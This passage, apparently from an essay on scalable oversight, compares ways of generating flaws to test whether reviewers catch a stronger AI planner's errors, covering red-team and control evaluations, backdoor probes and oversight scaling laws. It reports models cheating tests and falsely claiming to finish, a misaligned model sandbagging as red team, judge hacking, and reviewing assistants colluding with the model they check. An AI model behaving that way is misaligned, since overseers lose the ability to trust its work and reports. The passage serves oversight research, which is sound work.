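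Some flaws in a plan show only in their consequences, perhaps years later when a flood comes. Flaws may also be deliberate, and a planner with a hidden goal could choose which plan to spoil and when. Bowkis and colleagues set that possibility aside and argue that serious undetected errors are likely even from systems with no hidden goal.

The planner's mistakes may also be unlike human ones. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, a research agent writes a test of whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals and names the file `scheming_test.py`, so the model can tell what the test is for. Anyone could fix this in seconds, but a reviewer may not think to check the file name, because a human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake.

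Current models give some idea of where this could lead. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished in 29% of samples. Many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they may become harder to catch as tasks become more difficult.

### How the methods compare

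The table rates how well each method's errors represent these features.

| Feature | Best-of-N | Training for approval | Training to be wrong and convincing | Planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped by long training on approval | Partial | Good | Partial | Poor; partial with screening |
| Depends on knowledge reviewers lack | Good with a very strong model | Good if the experimenter can train a strong model | Good if the model is given the answer | Limited by the planter's knowledge |
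| Spread over many steps | Poor | Unknown | Poor so far | Good if designed that way |
| Visible only in consequences | Partial | Partial | Poor | Partial |
| Deliberate | Poor | Poor | Partial | Good |
| Unlike human mistakes | Good | Good | Good | Poor from people, partial from models |

Training for approval gets the top rating in the first row because it is the process that would shape the planner, though on a much smaller scale. Best-of-N applies the same kind of pressure to one output at a time, so the model can't learn a general way of getting past reviewers. A model that is also rewarded for being wrong learns from approval, but its training pushes it toward errors that ordinary training would never have favoured. A planted flaw hasn't been selected for winning approval unless someone screens it for that.

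Best-of-N has a practical advantage in matching a superhuman planner's knowledge, because outsiders can use it on the strongest models, which they usually can't train. Giving the model the correct answer, as Kim and Lee did with their sneaky translator, lets it write wrong solutions to problems it couldn't solve alone. But researchers can't use a flaw in these experiments if no person or test can identify it, however it was produced.

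All the automatic methods do worst on the third row. The sneaky prover's later solutions typically had a bad step surrounded by sound ones, and the game did not reward it for spreading the fault out. Selection would return a distributed flaw only if the model already made one. Existing experiments on approval training used short arguments and programs. A planter can design a distributed flaw, for instance by making two sections of a plan depend on the same false assumption. Bowkis and colleagues propose a larger version, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team looks for them with agents' help. The results would show which kinds of error, and how severe, get past each review process.

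For flaws that show only in their consequences, it matters when each method needs its reference labels. An experimenter who trains for approval can wait until after training to label only the wrong outputs that will go to reviewers. The softer best-of-N filter described earlier has the same advantage. Past decisions with known outcomes could supply those few labels. Training a model to be wrong requires a label for every output during training, and there are far too few well-documented past decisions for that. Someone who plants a flaw knows what it is but must still show that it would do harm, perhaps in a simulation.

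Selection and approval training bring out errors that nobody intends, which explains most of the row on deliberate flaws. Best-of-N is a better stand-in for deliberate flaws when the model argues for an assigned wrong answer, as in the debate experiments. A model trained to be wrong is deliberate only in a limited sense, because it errs whenever it can, whereas a scheming planner would presumably behave well almost everywhere and save its flaw for a plan that matters. An experimenter can imitate this by planting one serious flaw in a long series of good work, but then the experimenter, rather than the planner, chooses when the flaw appears.

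The last row depends on whether a person or a model makes the error. People plant flaws that occur to them, but models trained or sampled without a human plan make mistakes that people may not think of, such as the sneaky prover's claim that November has 11 days.

### From failure under weak pressure to failure under strong pressure

Experimenters might hope to draw a conclusion from mild tests like this:

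1. Reviewers accept many errors that a process has optimized only weakly for approval.
2. Stronger optimization would not make the errors easier to catch.
3. The planner's errors will have been under at least as much pressure, aimed at reviewers with the same weaknesses.
4. The people who review the planner's work will have no better help than those in the test.
5. Therefore, reviewers will accept many of the planner's errors.

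Experiments can establish the first premise directly, as Wen and colleagues did with a small programming model trained against two simple tests.

The premise about stronger optimization holds if the process optimizes human approval itself, because the best of 100 errors, as ranked by the reviewers, is at least as acceptable to them as the best of the first ten. It can fail when a proxy judge replaces the reviewers. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, approval eventually fell as training against a proxy rater continued. The premise can also fail when someone argues the other side. In Khan and colleagues' debates, stronger selection helped the side with the correct answer more.

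The planner's developers will decide whether it is trained under similar pressure. They could train it mainly on outcomes, or reward it for plans that weaker systems can check. It would then earn much of its approval by being right. The developers also control whether the fourth premise holds, and a poor result in a mild test is a reason to give reviewers better tools before they have to review the planner.

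The conclusion also covers only the share of errors that reviewers accept, not the number. Suppose one planner gets 10% of its plans wrong and reviewers accept half of those, so 5% of all its plans are bad and go ahead. If a better planner gets 1% wrong and reviewers accept 90% of those, only 0.9% of its plans are bad and go ahead. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each bad plan does, and people would probably trust the better planner with larger decisions.

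With those limits, the argument is reasonably sound. The only comparison it relies on is that the planner's errors are no easier to catch than those of the test's adversary. If reviewers can't catch a small model's errors, the developer must explain why they would catch the planner's.

### From surviving a red team to being safe

The reassuring argument needs much more:

1. A determined red team tried to get flaws past the reviewers, and they caught nearly all of them.
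2. The red team used its full ability.
3. The red team was at least as able as the planner.
4. The test flaws were no harder to hide than the flaws that matter.
5. Therefore, reviewers will catch nearly all of the planner's serious flaws.

A numerical example shows why the conclusion needs both the premise about ability and the premise about hiding. Suppose a flaw's d′ (how clearly reviewers can tell flawed outputs from correct ones) equals how conspicuous the flaw is minus how skilfully its author conceals it. If a test flaw has a conspicuousness of 3.5 and the red team's skill is 1, d′ is 2.5, and reviewers who reject 20% of correct outputs catch 95% of these flaws. If the planner's skill is 2 instead, or the real flaw's conspicuousness is only 2.5, d′ falls to 1.5 and the same reviewers catch about 74%.

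| Author and flaw | d′ | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Red team, test flaw | 2.5 | 95% |
| Planner, test flaw | 1.5 | 75% |
| Red team, real flaw | 1.5 | 75% |
| Planner, real flaw | 0.5 | 37% |

The test measures only the first row. A better author or a less conspicuous flaw alone lowers the catch rate by 20 points, and both together lower it by 58. An error therefore has to match a superhuman planner's flaws in both respects to stand in for them well.

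If a test flaw is easier to hide than the real one, reviewers who catch it should also catch the real one, so we can safely rely on a passing result. But reviewers may fail the test even though they would do well in practice. The most informative test flaw is therefore exactly as hard to hide as the real one.

Kirchner and colleagues build the premise about ability into their definition of a sound verifier, which must reject every wrong solution from provers of the same class as the one whose answers people want to use. The definition does not cover stronger provers. They also say that their attacks were far from complete, and that there is no simple way to check whether a verifier would resist every prover in the class.

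A red team's failure to mislead reviewers is good evidence that they catch errors only if the red team used its full ability. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) discusses the same difficulty in image recognition, where attackers alter a picture slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. If an attack finds nothing, the classifier may be robust or the attack may be weak. The paper proposes checking the attack on a test problem where a successful attack is known to exist. Experimenters could similarly test a red team on reviewers with a known blind spot, such as a time limit too short to open one of the files. If the red team doesn't exploit the blind spot, its failure against the real reviewers is weak evidence that they catch errors. The models in the code debates at New York University would have failed such a check, because they couldn't mislead even people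 who didn't know how to program.

When reviewers catch planted flaws, that also shows only that they can catch the kinds somebody planted, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out. They may catch every arithmetic error and still miss the shared flood plain.

Even if reviewers catch all of 100 independent test flaws, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. A 3% miss rate may be acceptable for software bugs, but not for plans where a single failure would be catastrophic.

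### Testing the model that will be deployed

The premise about ability would automatically be true if the red team were the planner itself. Some AI control researchers therefore argue that developers should run the test on the model they are about to deploy, in each setting where they plan to use it, which avoids having to extrapolate from weaker models to stronger ones.

The test starts with a proxy failure, a bad outcome that experimenters can observe and that is as hard for the model to cause unnoticed as the failure developers fear. If developers fear that a model will secretly undermine a data centre's security, the proxy could be deleting a particular file on a server that the model has no permission to use. Both require getting access to the server, which is most of the difficulty. The proxy is valid if the model could cause it unnoticed in exactly the cases where it could cause the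 feared failure unnoticed.

The developers then train a copy of the model to score as badly as possible on the hidden measure while keeping its approval within the range of ordinary training. They might require its average approval to beat the lowest tenth of scores from ordinary training, and forbid any single action that scores much worse than ordinary training ever produces. They can vary the weight on scoring badly to plot how much real quality the model can give up for each small loss of approval. The review process has failed if quality collapses while approval stays normal, and it is adequate for that model in that setting if the model can't do damage without losing approval. The test covers the whole process, including the people and any tools they use, not just a proxy rater.

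A misaligned model might underperform as the red team so that developers don't discover weaknesses it could exploit later. The proposers take this seriously but doubt that it defeats the method, because developers train the model to beat the review instead of merely asking it to. Training should bring out an ability if the model earns the reward often enough to learn from it. They admit that this fails if success requires a secret phrase that the model knows but never writes, since training then has no successful attempt to reinforce. In some cases, developers may only need to estimate how well the model could do, for instance from trends in smaller models. But this brings back extrapolation from weaker models, which the method was meant to avoid.

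A commenter raised the harder case of a model that can manipulate how training changes it. Such a model could also manipulate any test for that ability. The proposers reply that simpler related abilities should appear first, such as predicting how training on an example would affect a measurement of the model's internal state. Developers could test for these simpler abilities throughout training and on smaller models. These tests would warn them only if the simpler abilities do appear first.

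Another commenter thought the approach would work unless AI progress was so abrupt that weak and strong models had nothing in common. One of the proposers answered that the method doesn't depend on that similarity, because developers test the actual model. The commenter accepted this but still saw the results as evidence about how the review process would perform in unseen situations. The proposer didn't want to use the results that way at all and would repeat the test in every situation where the model is used.

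The case is less settled when AI systems help with the review, because the assistants might cooperate with the model they are checking. Developers would then have to test the whole arrangement at once. The proposers tried to define such a test formally and found counterexamples to every version, though they considered these unrealistic and thought common sense might be enough to recognize a real failure.

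The argument removes the need to extrapolate from weak models to strong ones. It still requires extrapolating from the proxy failure to the real one, which is the harder step for a planner. The proposers think the method suits flagrantly bad actions better than answers that are merely less helpful than they could be. A bad plan for a power grid may be more like a less helpful answer, since it involves no forbidden action and there is no file to watch. The method also depends on people being able to imagine the model's strategies. The proposers expect this to work for systems somewhat smarter than people but eventually to fail, and it could already fail for a planner far beyond human experts.

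### What happens as the capability gap grows

Until the planner exists, experimenters can at least measure how oversight changes as the gap widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this with language models on both sides. In each of four games, one model acts as overseer and another tries to defeat the oversight. The researchers gave every model separate ratings for the two roles, on the Elo scale used in chess. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

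1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An opponent 400 points ahead wins ten games for every one it loses. The researchers plotted the ratings against general ability, which they measured with Chatbot Arena scores.

| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Opponent's rating as general ability rises | Modelled success of nested oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia, a party game of hidden roles | Rises, more steeply | Rises | 13.5% |
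| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Finding hidden faults in code | Rises slowly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| A simulated escape by an AI system | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Nested oversight is a chain in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. The last column gives the rates when the final system's general ability is 400 points above the first overseer's, assuming the best number of links. The rates fall further for stronger systems.

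Human reviewers don't improve when models do, so the change in their catch rate depends only on how much a model's skill at getting past them rises with its general ability. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of a model's flaws, which is odds of four to one, and the next model is 400 Elo points more able. If skill at getting past reviewers doesn't rise with general ability, they still catch 80%. If it rises by half a point for every point of general ability, they catch 56%, and if it rises point for point, 29%. Catch rates for a single model can't show which of these applies, so an experimenter needs to test the same reviewers on the same tasks with models of several strengths.

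A flat line could also be misleading. Engels and colleagues expect skill at a task to stay level until a model is capable enough to attempt it, then rise, then level off once there is nothing left to learn. They saw this pattern when models wrote programs to play a simple counting game. If today's models are still below the threshold for deceiving reviewers, their results will look reassuringly flat until they reach it.

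The steep line in the code results reflects the more able models' technical skill rather than better concealment. A hidden fault counted only if the program still passed its ordinary tests and failed on a chosen input. More able models met these conditions more often, but when they did, they were no better at getting the fault past the overseer. An experiment that confirms every planted flaw before review, as recommended earlier, would remove this advantage and might show no trend.

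Even the most able models got past the weakest overseers only about half the time. The modelled 10% therefore seems to rely on extending the fitted lines beyond the systems tested. No people took part, and the researchers say many of the faults would have been obvious to a human reader.

It's also unclear whether the gap is the right thing to measure. According to *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), how quickly a model in training learns to exploit its judge may depend on the gap between them or simply on how good the judge is. Making the judge weaker changes both, so separating the two explanations requires comparing model-judge pairs with similar gaps but judges of different quality. In the main experiments, the judges were between one and 16 times as large as the model in training, so the results don't show what happens when the judge is weaker than the model. An additional,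 smaller judge solved school mathematics problems about as well as the model did, so it didn't provide a clean test either.

The same doubt applies to using weak models in place of people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, all the judges faced the same debater, and the researchers measured how much each judge knew about the topic beforehand, which let them separate prior knowledge from what the judges learned in the debate. People corrected their judgments but weaker models did not, so a curve for model overseers may fall faster than one for people.

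How much the gap matters also depends on the help reviewers get. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that showing a critic's argument beside a stronger model's answer helps weaker judges reward that model. Unlike many debaters, the critic doesn't have to defend a false position, so its role is closer to checking than to advocacy. However, the reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* suggests that people did well in an earlier experiment partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve, so good results with an old model may not hold for a new one, even if nobody makes the new one more deceptive.

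### Findings that did not carry over

Wen and colleagues tested whether a method that catches one kind of error also catches others, as it would if all kinds were equally good substitutes. They used probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. They started with a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues had built in 2024 to catch a model with a planted backdoor, which wrote flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared. The probe compares the model's activations when it affirms that it is a helpful AI with those when it denies it. It reached an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that if shown one flawed and one sound case, it would rank them correctly 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

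A similar method did little better than guessing on the model that Wen and colleagues trained for approval. The result they reported was the best they found after trying to improve the method with a small neural network and a search over the model's layers and the training settings.

A plausible explanation is that the backdoored model switches between two ways of behaving, and a probe can detect the switch. The approval-trained model has no trigger and may not represent its wrong programs as wrong. But the comparison involves only one model of each kind, and the two differ in other ways besides whether someone intended the flaws. The approval-trained model also comes from the setup whose faults Chandna and colleagues criticized. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a detector on planted flaws alone. Reviewers who practise on planted flaws might also miss approval-optimized errors,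 and an experimenter can check by testing them on such errors afterwards.

Kirchner and colleagues found that a model's work can become hard to judge even when the model isn't trained to please a reviewer. Before their prover-verifier game, they trained a model only to reach the right answers to grade-school mathematics problems. It succeeded, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately and more slowly than solutions the model wrote before this training. The decline was greatest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

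This is compatible with the finding by Wen and colleagues that models trained on true correctness misled people far less than those trained for approval, because the two experiments measured different things. Kirchner and colleagues counted all mistaken judgements, including rejections of correct work, while Wen and colleagues looked at how often people accepted wrong work. Someone who can't follow a solution may reject it whether it is right or wrong, which leads to many mistakes but few false approvals. But if a planner has an excellent record, reviewers who can't follow its plans may approve them out of trust, so an unreadable error could get through without having been made persuasive.

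Experiments on approval-optimized errors would therefore be more informative if they also tested reviewers on errors from a model trained only on correctness. If reviewers accept both kinds equally often, pressure for approval may not be the main problem.

Model judges and people may also miss different errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in models that check clinical notes. None of the five kinds of remedy it tested, including different instructions and repeated votes, made detection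 good enough to use. People may not share this weakness. In an earlier study of AI-drafted messages to patients, doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, whether omissions or false statements. That was a different task, so the comparison is only suggestive.

If the difference is real, screening with a model judge would skew an experiment toward omissions. Suppose a planter writes equal numbers of omissions and false statements, and the judge misses 80% of the omissions and 30% of the false statements. Of the flaws that survive, 73% are omissions. But if people miss both kinds equally often, the screening hasn't made the flaws any harder for them to catch. Adding more judges could make this worse, as the seven errors that survived all of Litvak's systems suggest. Omissions are still worth testing, since a plan can easily fail because of something it leaves out. But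 the experimenter should decide how many to include instead of letting that depend on what the judge misses.

### Which method for which question

An experiment to test whether ordinary training makes errors harder to catch has to train the model for approval, because that is the process being tested. Rewarding the model for being wrong would introduce the effect that the experiment is meant to detect.

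A developer who wants to know whether anything could get past a review process should train a model to be wrong and convincing. One reliable way past the review is enough to show that something could, whether or not ordinary training would have found it. To conclude that nothing could, the developer should train the model it plans to deploy. If training is impossible, best-of-N is the next choice, but failing to find a way past the review is then weaker evidence that none exists, because selection can't find flaws that the model almost never produces.

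Best-of-N suits the more immediate question of how often these reviewers would miss the worst mistakes of the strongest model now available. It keeps the capability gap as large as current models allow. The answer becomes outdated with the next model, but the measurement is easy to repeat, and a series of results would show the trend.

Planting flaws is better for finding out where a review breaks down, because the experimenter knows which flaw the reviewer should have found. It is also currently the only practical way to study flaws spread over many steps, or a single act of sabotage in a long stretch of good work.

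Combining methods helps when one supplies what another lacks. For example, training a model can make a deceptive pattern common enough for selection to find. If one in 100 of a model's wrong outputs uses the pattern, a sample of 16 wrong outputs contains it 15% of the time. If training raises the share to one in five, the sample contains it 97% of the time, and selection can then pick the most convincing instance. Planters can also study a trained model's errors and insert errors with the same patterns into the work of a much stronger model that they couldn't train. This preserves the capability gap and lets them set the severity, though they can copy only the patterns they have noticed.

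Combining training, selection and screening adds less than it seems to when all three use the same model as judge, because a single quirk of that model could let an error through every stage. Using a different judge at each stage reduces this risk, unless the judges share a weakness, such as failing to notice omissions.

Giving the same reviewers several kinds of error on the same tasks may be the most informative approach. If they miss planted, selected and trained errors about equally often, it matters less how closely each kind resembles the planner's flaws, because the result doesn't depend on one way of making errors. If they catch 80% of the planted errors but only 40% of the trained ones, the experimenter should expect a planner with long training on approval to have flaws more like the trained ones. The experimenter should also look for what made the trained errors harder to see.
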